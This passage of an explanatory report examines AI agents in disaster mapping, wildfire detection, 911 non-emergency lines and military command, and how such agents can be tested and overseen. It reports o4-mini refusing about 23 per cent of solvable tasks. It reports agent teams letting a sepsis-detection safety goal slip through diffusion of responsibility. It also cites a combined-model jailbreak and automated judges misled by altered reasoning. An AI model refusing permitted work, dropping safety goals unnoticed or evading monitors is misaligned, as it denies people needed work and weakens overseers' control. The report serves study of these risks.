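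GeoFaham, built by Danish and colleagues, relies more on outside checks. One agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to four specialist agents. Before a later step uses a result, the system checks properties such as its coordinates and coverage, and makes a new plan if something is missing. Large maps stay in a separate store and the agents exchange only labels and short descriptions, which makes it harder to lose a date or a boundary between steps. On a test designed by its developers, GeoFaham scored 0.940 and Codex scored 0.879, with the largest gains in choosing the right data and in handling place and time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because GeoFaham also differs from Codex in its specialists and its store.

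Training can make the steps more reliable. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents on a small language model and wrote a "contract" for every subtask, stating what the agent must deliver and on what evidence, so that software could check each step. Without special training, the small model answered 2.53 per cent of questions correctly alone and 22.93 per cent as a team. After training on corrected mistakes and on rewards for meeting the contracts, the team reached 90.11 per cent. GPT-5.5, a far larger model working alone without this training, scored 61.99 per cent.

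The training and test questions came from the same five families of tasks, including finding safe routes through floods. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn a known routine very well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a disaster with a new kind of damage or an unfamiliar sensor. Such a model may still meet most of the needs of an emergency service that prepares the same few maps after every flood.

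### When the right answer is "unknown"

Sometimes no tool sequence can answer the question. Clouds may cover the town, the satellite may not have passed over since the earthquake, or the pixels may be too large to show a car. A good analyst would leave that part of the map blank and say why. DORA gives no credit for declining to answer, and Angelidis and colleagues found that only three of the 12 benchmarks they examined included unanswerable tasks. None measured calibration, so responders have little evidence on whether they can trust an agent's stated confidence.

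A model that is good at solving tasks may still be poor at recognising impossible ones. In GeoBenchX, one of the three benchmarks with impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of eight models on solvable tasks but rejected only 17 per cent of the impossible ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90 per cent, but according to the re-analysis it also refused about 23 per cent of the tasks it could have solved. These are old models, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

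How cautious an agent should be depends on how soon someone can check the roads it is unsure about. If a helicopter crew can look within ten minutes, the agent should readily hand over doubtful cases. If nobody can check for a day, a rough map with the uncertain roads clearly marked is more useful than none. An agent that reports only the shortest route gives the dispatcher no way to decide whether to wait for a check or act on uncertain information.

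### What emergency offices can buy

Research prototypes are not yet ready for a county emergency office to use. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, searched for AI products that could support emergency management. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,179 products from 717 companies. These products use many kinds of AI, and most may not be agents. About half were built for emergency management or had already been used in it, and more than 40 per cent were general-purpose.

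Most of these products do only part of a job, so an office would have to combine several to complete one task. One product might detect damaged buildings, another plan routes and a third draft the report. Combining them recreates DORA's most common error in a new form, because each product may pass the next one the wrong file, an old map or a damage scale that the next product reads differently. One product in five cannot work without another. Few help separate organisations coordinate, although a large disaster involves many organisations.

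A disaster can also disable the tools meant to help people respond to it. Most of the products stop working when the internet connection fails, and 68 per cent of the companies do not publicly offer technical help around the clock. An office could prepare by storing road maps, lists of clinics and a language model on its own computers. The loss in quality might be small, since Gemma 4 31B, a model that an organisation can download and run itself, scored 51.17 per cent on DORA, less than three percentage points below the highest score. The office would still need electricity and some way to receive new images, such as a satellite link or a drone.

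Buyers have little information for comparing products. Jensen and colleagues found that most companies do not publish prices and that externally verifiable evidence of sound AI governance is rare. The researchers relied mainly on public information, used language models to collect much of it, and did not test the products or observe anyone using them. Their count therefore covers what companies offer and does not show whether the products work. They recommend an independent clearing house to evaluate products for emergency managers, which would be especially valuable to offices too small to run their own trials.

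### Who checks the map

More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and almost a quarter have no dedicated staff (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026). The report, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, was written for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, and draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations.

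The officials most often named situational awareness as their greatest challenge, which means turning reports from many sources into a picture they can act on. Their systems often cannot exchange data, so staff copy it by hand. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," one county official said. This is a strong argument for better software, though a common data format for the existing systems would solve some of the problem even without an agent.

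Officials already use chatbots to take notes, translate messages, research plans and design exercises. One state official said that using a language model had cut the time to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. In another jurisdiction, a model reduced the cost of outside help with a document-heavy process by more than 90 per cent. Participants reported these savings themselves, and both involve paperwork, where a person can correct a mistake before it does harm. Even so, an emergency manager who works alone and saves two days on a form can spend that time in the field.

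The participants wanted a person to validate AI output before anyone acts on it, and some feared that less experienced staff would miss errors. In a small office, the only person who could check a map is also answering the phones and briefing the mayor. Checking 40 maps at ten minutes each would take that person nearly seven hours. Offices could arrange in advance for analysts outside the disaster area, in a neighbouring county or at state level, to check maps for them. They could also check only the maps that would change a decision, such as where to send the one available ambulance.

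### Use in real disasters

No AI agent appears to have been documented doing all of this work, from image to route or relief plan, for responders during a real disaster. DORA, GeoDisaster and GeoFaham all use records of past events. *DisasterAgent* (2026), an agent that writes disaster reports from satellite images, also has only benchmark results. Its average report score was 13.5 per cent higher than that of the language model it is built on, and it improved descriptions of damage much more than advice on restoration.

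A few projects come closer to practical use. The World Institute on Disability's *Global Disability Leadership in Disaster Response* lists an "AI agent" from 2025 that matches the needs of disability-led organisations with relief resources, but names no disaster in which anyone relied on it. The open-source project open-sar-cop lets an agent assemble public information into a map of a disaster. It includes an example about a 2026 landslide in Rasuwa, Nepal, though there is no sign that rescuers there used the map.

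Some agencies may be using agents without publishing anything about it, which would prevent other responders from learning from their mistakes. Angelidis and colleagues propose that researchers start more safely by replaying past emergencies from the archives of mapping services, which contain the original requests, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. An agent would receive only what the analysts had at each hour, and researchers could compare its maps with the analysts' maps for accuracy and speed. No such study of a mapping agent has appeared yet. Until one does, Angelidis and colleagues would limit agents to finding images, answering simple questions and drafting maps for an analyst to edit. That limit is reasonable for rescue routes, but an agency with no analyst may have to choose between a doubtful map and no map.

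## Wildfire cameras and emergency phone lines

Researchers have tested mapping agents mainly on records of past disasters, but two other kinds of civilian system are already in daily use. In California, software searches images from mountaintop cameras for smoke. Across the United States, voice agents answer routine calls for the centres that also handle 911 emergency calls.

The camera software is a detector, not an AI agent, because it applies the same routine to every image, though it can turn and zoom a camera. The voice agents are narrow AI agents because they choose their questions, look up answers and decide when to pass a call to a person. Tools that only translate or transcribe a call are not agents.

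### From a photograph to a fire engine

The University of California San Diego runs the camera network, ALERTCalifornia, and the state firefighting agency, CAL FIRE, uses it to find fires. According to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*, each camera turns full circle every two minutes, day and night, taking 12 photographs that software from DigitalPath, a Californian company, searches for smoke. Microsoft, a technology partner, says the system then compares camera angles to verify the location before it sends an alert.

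The alert goes to one of CAL FIRE's dispatch centres. A red box on the screen marks the suspected smoke, which a member of staff told KESQ "needs a second set of eyes". Staff zoom in and send engines if they decide it is a fire. At 2.33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, for example, staff received an alert about a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento, before anyone had called 911. They confirmed it, and a crew put the fire out before it spread beyond an area 30 feet square.

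With 1,200 cameras, this routine produces about 10 million images a day (1,200 × 12 × 720). Falko Kuester, one of the network's leaders, gave the same figure in Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). At that volume, wrongly flagging even one image in a million would produce about ten false alarms a day, roughly twice the number of real fires the cameras detected on an average day in 2024.

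### How often the cameras beat the first call

The published counts come from CAL FIRE, not an independent evaluation. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023) reported the 2023 figures, Government Technology reported those for 2024, and Connecticut Public reported those for 2025. The running total is from CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, which does not give a starting date.

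| Period | Fires the cameras picked up | Of these, before any 911 call |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly two months in summer 2023 | Not given | 77 |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 |
| 2025 | Not given | 915 |
| Running total in 2026 | 3,600 | More than half |

In 2024 the cameras detected fires before the first emergency call in 38 per cent of their detections. Those early detections covered only 8 per cent of the 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's jurisdiction. If the running total includes all of the 2024 detections, the cameras came first in more than 60 per cent of the detections from outside that year. Either the system has improved or the agency has changed how it counts.

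CAL FIRE does not appear to have published how far ahead of emergency calls its cameras typically detect fires. The known examples are successes, such as a fire near Fresno that a camera detected 20 minutes before the first call, according to Climate Central. Microsoft mentions a lead of up to two and a half hours. The advantage is probably greatest in rural areas at night, since city residents with mobile phones report a fire almost as soon as it starts.

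There is no official figure for missed fires either. The cameras did not detect 5,885 of the fires in 2024, but the software was not at fault for many of these. A camera cannot photograph smoke behind a mountain or at the bottom of a canyon, and some fires presumably went out before much smoke had risen. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (Puech, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 50 per cent of 817 Californian ignitions in 2024 were within 10 kilometres of a camera and 93 per cent within 32 kilometres. These figures are upper limits on the share of fires the cameras could detect, because the calculation ignores hills and haze and assumes the software never misses a fire within range.

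The only public evidence on false alarms in CAL FIRE's system dates from the 2023 trial. The software reported 128 incidents before any 911 call, and CAL FIRE confirmed 77 of them as fires, so about four in ten early alerts did not lead to a confirmed fire. Engineers have since adjusted the software to ignore some recurring causes of false alarms, such as steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County.

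### What independent tests found

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies electricity to much of northern and central California, carried out the most informative field test. It tried products from three suppliers on 160 of the network's cameras, but did not test the software that CAL FIRE uses. PG&E's *EPIC 3.45 Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024) sets out targets that the company fixed in advance. By the final phase, a product had to report 95 per cent of daytime fires within five minutes of smoke entering the picture, and its alerts could lag behind existing sources by a median of no more than two minutes. No more than 10 per cent of its alerts could concern fires that staff already knew about.

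The three products consistently identified fires, but not consistently faster than PG&E's staff, who were already following other agencies' alerts and checking the cameras. Their estimates of a fire's location were often more than a mile out. False alerts and repeated alerts about the same fire made it hard for analysts to set priorities. PG&E bought none of the three products. It reported, without giving figures, that a fourth supplier, which was developing a single system for the whole network, came close to the targets.

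Laboratory tests suggest why early smoke is hard to detect. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two small image-recognition models to catch 95 per cent of images containing fire or smoke. The models caught more than 99 per cent of images with both, but only about 91 to 92 per cent of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a wildfire. Making the models more sensitive produced many more false alarms, typically from fog and clouds.

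General-purpose AI models would be a poor replacement for these detectors. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 224 pictures from 17 fires. They found 51 to 64 per cent of the smoke. When they also received a reference picture from the same camera, they found 55 to 74 per cent, but four of the six raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 2 to 6 per cent of clear pictures. On a network that takes 10 million pictures a day, 2 per cent would be 200,000 false alarms a day. Such a model might still be useful for checking the few pictures a detector has already selected.

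### Why checking an alert costs so little

A dispatcher can check a camera alert quickly because the picture contains most of the evidence. The dispatcher does not have to reconstruct what the software did, as a commander would have to with a targeting agent that had searched dozens of sources. According to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*, 21 dispatch centres have had the tool since September 2023. If each check takes a minute, 100 alerts in a day would take these centres less than two hours in total. Letting the software send engines by itself would save very little time.

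A false alarm that gets past the dispatcher also does limited harm, because a crew that finds only fog can turn back. CAL FIRE therefore starts its response while it checks the picture, which avoids most of the delay. Its intelligence chief, Phillip SeLegue, told Climate Central that when a detection arrives, "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it".

False alarms do more harm when many fires are burning, because an engine sent to one is unavailable for a real fire. In OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026), RAND researcher Patrick Roberts says that false alarms can take considerable time and attention. Pano AI, which sells a similar service in 17 states, has its own staff review every alert before customers receive it. Its cameras have mistaken a snow blower for smoke. The service costs around $50,000 a year per camera,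 including risk analysis and a monitoring centre open day and night, so fire services pay for some of the checking that their own staff would otherwise do.

### Voice agents on the non-emergency line

Dispatch centres usually have a second number for non-emergencies such as noise complaints, parking fines and fallen trees, and the same staff often answer both lines. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 per cent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a December survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure does not show how many have gone beyond evaluation. Respondents thought AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

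A common product is Ava, from the Seattle company Aurelian. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, as Police1 describes it, a caller states the problem in ordinary language. If it is a parking ticket, Ava asks where the caller received it and routes the call to the right municipality. Three kinds of event send a call to a person in the counties that use agents of this name:

- The caller mentions something that may be an emergency. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* lists "injuries", "weapons" and "crash" among the words that Ava recognises.
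- The agent cannot understand what the caller needs. This is one of the "fail-safes" in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, according to Police1.
- The caller asks for a person.

In Clark County, Washington, the information the agent has gathered goes with the call, so the caller does not have to start again (CRESA's *Meet AVA*).

New Orleans has put an AI agent on its 911 line for times when many people call about the same incident. The agent asks callers whether they are calling about that incident. Those who say yes can receive information, and those who say no go to a human dispatcher, according to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026). The city's 911 agency says that AI will not handle emergency calls. But a caller who says yes to a question about a car crash may be trapped in one of the cars, or may have seen a victim nobody else has reported. The agent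 should therefore also ask whether the caller is hurt or has seen something new.

### The case for answering by machine

Centres adopt these agents mainly because they lack staff. The centre in Volusia County, Florida, receives about 1,000 non-emergency calls and 800 to 1,000 emergency calls a day, according to ClickOrlando (2025). A dispatcher in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, told CBS 58 that 100 calls in an eight-hour shift is not unusual, which leaves less than five minutes for each (*Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*). Non-emergency callers wait on hold while dispatchers deal with crashes.

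Hiring more operators does not always prevent long waits. Toronto filled 90 operator positions in 2025, but in a case that became public that August, someone reporting the shooting of a teenager waited six minutes and 42 seconds for an answer. Waits on the city's non-emergency line reportedly reached 12 hours. An AI agent that answers at once is clearly better than a wait that long for a caller with a noise complaint.

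Call centres also turn to AI because of language barriers. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that a regional centre in Massachusetts planned a multilingual agent for non-emergency calls. On emergency calls, translation software can help a dispatcher start at once instead of waiting for an interpreter, and a written transcript lets the dispatcher check an address they misheard. The dispatcher still makes the decision, but a mistranslated symptom could mislead them.

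### What the call figures leave out

Officials in Volusia County say their agent has resolved 98.5 per cent of non-emergency reports (FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*). In Monterey County, California, an AI system resolved 2,920 of the 9,635 calls it received in April 2024, or 30 per cent, according to the county's 911 director in NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. Monterey's system is not necessarily worse, because its percentage covers every call it received, including those it was right to pass on, while Volusia's covers only non-emergency reports.

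Neither figure is an error rate, because a call can end without a transfer when the agent solves the problem, when the caller believes a wrong answer, or when the caller gives up. Counts of calls handled measure use rather than accuracy, as with the 35,000 calls in CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

The most serious error would be to treat an emergency as routine, and this could happen often without affecting the published percentages. If one in 100 callers to Volusia's non-emergency line had a real emergency, and the agent failed to recognise one in 50 of those, it would miss an emergency every five days, or 73 a year, while sorting 99.98 per cent of calls correctly. Both rates are invented, because no centre appears to have published the real ones. When CBS 58's reporters called Waukesha's agent about chest pain, it transferred them to a dispatcher.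 That is reassuring, but it was a single call about one of the best-known symptoms.

Better evidence exists about software that helps to prioritise emergency calls. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested a program that analysed calls and alerted the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. Among the confirmed arrests that the program had detected, dispatchers recognised 93 per cent when they received the alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than one in five alerts concerned a confirmed arrest. The program predates today's language models, but the trial shows that software can detect emergencies well without improving dispatchers' performance.

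### Callers who do not sound urgent

People do not always name their emergency. Someone who says "my husband is asleep and I can't wake him" has used none of the three words in Milwaukee Magazine's list. A modern language model would probably recognise the danger, but the task is harder when a caller is a small child, has slurred speech after a stroke, or pretends to order a pizza because a violent partner is in the room. A strong accent or a poor line adds to the difficulty. An experienced call-taker can also miss these signs, so a fair test would use the same recorded calls for both the model and the call-taker.

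Centres can reduce the risk by having the agent transfer calls on slight suspicion. An unnecessary transfer, such as one for a driver who wants the report on last month's crash, takes perhaps half a minute of a dispatcher's time, while a missed heart attack may be fatal. The rule used for isolating a hospital server, to act when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, therefore gives a very low threshold here. But an unnecessary transfer does more harm when every dispatcher is busy.

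### When the fallback is overloaded

The main safeguard on these lines is transfer to a human, which works only if someone is free to answer. In Arlington County, Virginia, callers who opt out of the automated service join the queue for non-emergency calls, according to *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*. After the time spent with the automated service, they may wait another minute on a quiet day, but could wait much longer in a storm.

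Automation helps in a storm, because many callers report the same fallen trees and power cuts. Arlington first used its system in earnest during a violent windstorm, when the system could refer callers to an existing online page for such reports. Whether this is enough to keep up with demand depends on the share of calls the system resolves. Suppose ten call-takers can each handle 12.5 calls an hour, the pace of the busy Waukesha shift, and a storm brings 300 calls an hour to the non-emergency line. If the agent resolves 30 per cent, as in Monterey, 210 calls remain for people who can answer 125, and the queue grows by 85 an hour even if nobody calls 911. The agent would have to resolve just over 58 per cent to stop the queue from growing.

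The same storm might also cut the agent's power or internet connection, and all 300 callers would then need a person. The US cyber security agency, CISA (2025), also warns that attackers may target AI systems in emergency centres, and that an outside company may be processing the data. A centre can use an agent to relieve its staff, but it should still have enough people for a day without the agent. If it leaves posts empty because the agent copes on ordinary days, it will be short of staff when the agent fails.

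Urgent transfers should never join the ordinary queue. A centre could put them ahead of routine calls and have the agent tell callers to hang up and dial 911 if nobody answers. Waukesha's agent already offers callers that choice during transfers.

### How soon someone notices a mistake

The two systems differ most in what happens after an error.

| Mistake | Who could notice it, and when | Can anyone undo it? |
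|---|---|---|
| A camera alert for fog | The dispatcher, on opening the picture | Yes, engines can turn back |
| No camera alert for a real fire | A 911 caller, within minutes in a town but perhaps hours later in a forest | Partly, because crews can still come but the fire has grown |
| A voice agent transfers a routine call | The call-taker, within seconds | Yes, though someone else may have waited longer |
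| A voice agent treats an emergency as routine | The caller, if able to insist or dial 911; otherwise perhaps nobody until much later | Often not |

A missed emergency on the phone is particularly hard to catch because the caller stops seeking help, believing that it is on its way or isn't needed. If a camera misses a wildfire, other people can still report the smoke.

Checking a voice agent's decisions as they happen would mean listening to every call, which would take almost as much staff time as answering them. This is a reason to give the agent fewer decisions to make, although in other settings the time needed for checking is often a reason to let software act alone. An agent can tell callers when the court opens with little supervision, but if it decides whether a fall down the stairs can wait until morning, a person needs to confirm that decision before the call ends.

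Checking afterwards takes less staff time. In Volusia County, staff read the agent's reports in full. At a minute each, 1,000 reports a day would take about 17 hours to read, compared with 80 hours to answer the calls at the Waukesha pace. If staff read the reports promptly, they could catch an emergency in time to help. But a report contains only what the agent recorded, so staff would also have to listen to a random sample of calls and to every call in which the caller hung up early.

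## Testing an agent before and after it is put to use

Staff at a dispatch centre can listen to a sample of recorded calls and count the emergencies their voice agent missed. A targeting agent is harder to check, because people may discover its mistakes only after a strike, or never. When the Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, it promised that the system would be "subject to rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The value of that promise depends on how much testers can learn about an agent and whether the department has enough of them.

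The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent office for checking that new weapons work. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost nearly 100 civilian posts. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*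 (2026).

Hegseth has also named test and evaluation among the areas where he wants to remove "barriers" to military AI. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that a special team can waive any requirement that is not in law. None of this shows how the Pentagon is testing Agent Network. But a smaller office can examine fewer claims, so choosing the right ones matters more.

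### A claim, the evidence and the argument between them

Testers can set out the case for a system as an assurance case, which consists of a claim that the system is acceptable, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. For an agent that identifies vessels for a warship, a small one might look like this:

- **Claim:** on night watches in a particular strait, the agent labels fewer than 1 in 200 fishing boats as hostile.
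- **Evidence:** testers replay the records of 600 fishing boats, and the agent labels none of them as hostile.
- **Argument:** the 600 boats resemble those the ship will meet, the agent on board is the same as the one in the test, and the records contain what the agent would see at sea.

The evidence is statistically sufficient, since 600 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 1 in 200 with 95 per cent confidence (3 ÷ 600). The argument that the agent will perform as well at sea is weaker. There, it might request a helicopter image, but the testers can't replay an image that nobody took. After three weeks on board, the agent will also have a memory that the tested copy lacked.

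Richard and colleagues consider the argument the part most likely to fail for agents in general. If it does fail, a test programme can meet every procedural requirement and still provide little evidence of how the system will behave in service. They also separate testing from the decision to field a system. That decision involves military need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. That person may have good reasons to accept a weak case, but needs to know that it is weak.

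### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

To find out where the argument fails, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system being tested and compared them with seven properties of agents. An agent may keep memories between sessions, change its priorities, connect to new tools, devise new actions, choose its own sources, behave more variably with every step, and delegate work to other agents.

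These properties weaken all eight of the assumptions that the review identified.

| Group | What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | It combines its tools into new actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It picks its sources while it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | It gains tools or subagents after approval |
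| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process | Small early differences grow from step to step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together as they did alone | Each agent works from text that another agent has just written |
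| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It works fast, changes and delegates |

Specifiability matters because testers can't try every case, so they sort cases into classes and try a few from each. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent that reassigns military units makes two proposals. One would move a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other would remove the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both count as "one unit reassigned", so a tester who samples a single case may pick the harmless one. Finer classes would separate the two proposals, but only if someone thought of the distinction beforehand.

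The review describes an agent that maintains a shared map for warships. The agent chooses which sensors to consult, so it also decides where the map has gaps and whether it has filled them. Testers who relied on its own list of gaps would miss any it had overlooked. They need an independent record of where every vessel was, which they can get in an exercise but rarely in a war. Experiments are also harder to interpret, because if testers add fog and the agent switches sensors, they cannot easily tell which change made the map worse.

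If a planning agent's output is unstable, two headquarters can give it the same inputs and receive different plans, though neither headquarters has made a mistake. Changes in the agent's priorities are even harder to judge. An agent that moves fuel from one front to another may be responding correctly to new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent, and the order looks the same in both cases. Testers could catch some of the misreadings by rerunning the scenario with no new intelligence, because the agent would then have no reason to change its priorities.

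Composability fails when parts that work alone do not work together. Suppose one subagent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but the combined plan will not work if they assume different dates. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the problem. Combining models can also weaken security. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

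The review illustrates supervisability with the unit-reassigning agent, which issues proposals as fast as the situation changes. The officer therefore has the least time to consider each proposal when the battle is moving fastest. Approval rates do not show whether the officer is coping, because they rise both when the proposals improve and when approval becomes routine. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject a proposal, and why. Testers could also plant proposals known to be bad during exercises. An officer who approves 99 per cent of all proposals but rejects nine out of ten planted ones is still exercising judgement.

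Richard and colleagues do not assess how testers could restore supervisability, because that would require experiments with human operators and a stable baseline of the agent's performance. They conclude that, for now, the commitment to human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator" and not on evidence that the operator exercises control.

The review is also limited to public documents, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The team inferred the eight weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, and ran no experiments. The review therefore identifies what is missing from the published case for such systems, but cannot show that any particular system is unsafe.

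### Why teams of agents check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), a study of software development, provides experimental evidence on composability. It compared how a single agent and a team of nine agents, all running on the same model, did the same job. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

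In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 cases. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient ((27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100).

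The second task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. It had a similar conflict, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the teams fell short of a single agent on safety.

| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
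| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to deal with. They had a language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours,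 the difference fell to 4 points. On the news task, the difference fell only from 12 points to 10, a change that could be due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better than the news result.

Even the sepsis result should be read with caution. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the checking, so they cannot prove that less checking caused the lower scores. The language model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The safety score ignores cost, so a program that treats every patient scores 100 per cent. A lower score may mean that a team gave more weight to its budget, one of its two instructions. A hospital might want to make that choice itself, and the danger is that a team will make it without any of its members detecting it.

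Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and appointed one programmer to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. That programmer had authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A military planning system could use the same arrangement, with one agent responsible for checking that the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans fit together. Buyers would still have to test the complete team, because the study covered only Claude models and no military tasks.

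### Claims narrow enough to test

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". They derive ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, though many of the methods they would need are new and unproven in military use.

A tester can start by limiting the mission. Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then sample test cases from within those limits. A headquarters could similarly approve an agent to suggest supply routes for up to five brigades, using four named databases. It could also cap the number of steps, because the mapping agents in the DORA benchmark did much worse on tasks that needed many tool calls. Such limits are harder to maintain in war than on a road, since an enemy will try to create situations the testers left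 out.

Testers need to judge every step an agent takes, as well as its final answer. An agent may recommend the right route using last month's map only because the road hasn't changed since. Conventional software can check the agent's log to see whether it followed some rules, such as consulting the list of protected sites before ranking any strikes. This works even if the agent words its reports differently every time.

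Judging whether the agent interpreted a vague report sensibly is harder. Testers increasingly use a second language model for such questions, but these automated judges need testing too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording the marking instructions without changing their meaning led to different verdicts. In another experiment, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Automated judges are therefore more useful for picking out runs for a person to read than for certifying a system.

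As in PocketAgents, separate software can also enforce some limits while the agent runs. Testers can examine this software with established methods because it does not depend on how the model reasons. But the rules have to be precise, such as "send nothing outside the headquarters network". Software cannot enforce a rule like "follow the commander's intent".

Testers can also measure how much an agent varies by running the same case many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose two agents each get 90 of 100 cases right. The first always fails the same ten cases, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing any case. Running each case once cannot distinguish them, but running each case ten times will. The two agents need different remedies. A headquarters can keep the first agent away from the kind of case it fails, but running that agent several times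 and taking the majority answer would not help. With the second agent, the majority answer from three runs would be right about 97 per cent of the time if the errors are independent.

### When the evidence expires

Test results for a conventional system usually remain valid until someone changes its software. An agent can also change as its memory grows, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. In the warship scenario, the officer starting a watch inherits both the agent's observations from previous watches and its guesses about them, and may be unable to tell them apart.

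The underlying model may also change faster than testers can evaluate it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If a full set of tests takes six weeks from that release, the results would arrive at least 12 days after the new model goes into use.

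Richard and colleagues therefore propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, Army Cyber Command's approval of an agent might end after three months, or sooner if the agent receives a new model or data source. Decision-makers can also agree in advance on a limited range of changes that do not require new approval, as the US medical device regulator does.

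An approval should also expire if the agent's behaviour changes too much. To detect this, testers can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give both versions a sample of the same live inputs. Suppose two identical copies give different answers in about 12 of 200 cases because of ordinary variation. If the agent in service and the frozen copy differ in 30, the agent has almost certainly changed. The change may be an improvement, for instance if the agent has learned that a harbour is closed, so people have to review the cases where the answers differ. Unlike a frozen copy, monitoring software that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may adjust to a slow decline and never raise an alarm.

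If the change is wrong, it may be difficult to remove. Deleting a false report is not enough, because its contents can remain in summaries, in other agents' memories and in plans that relied on it. The system needs to record where each piece of information came from and what the agents derived from it. Richard and colleagues note that deployed systems seldom keep such records.

### A single score for human control

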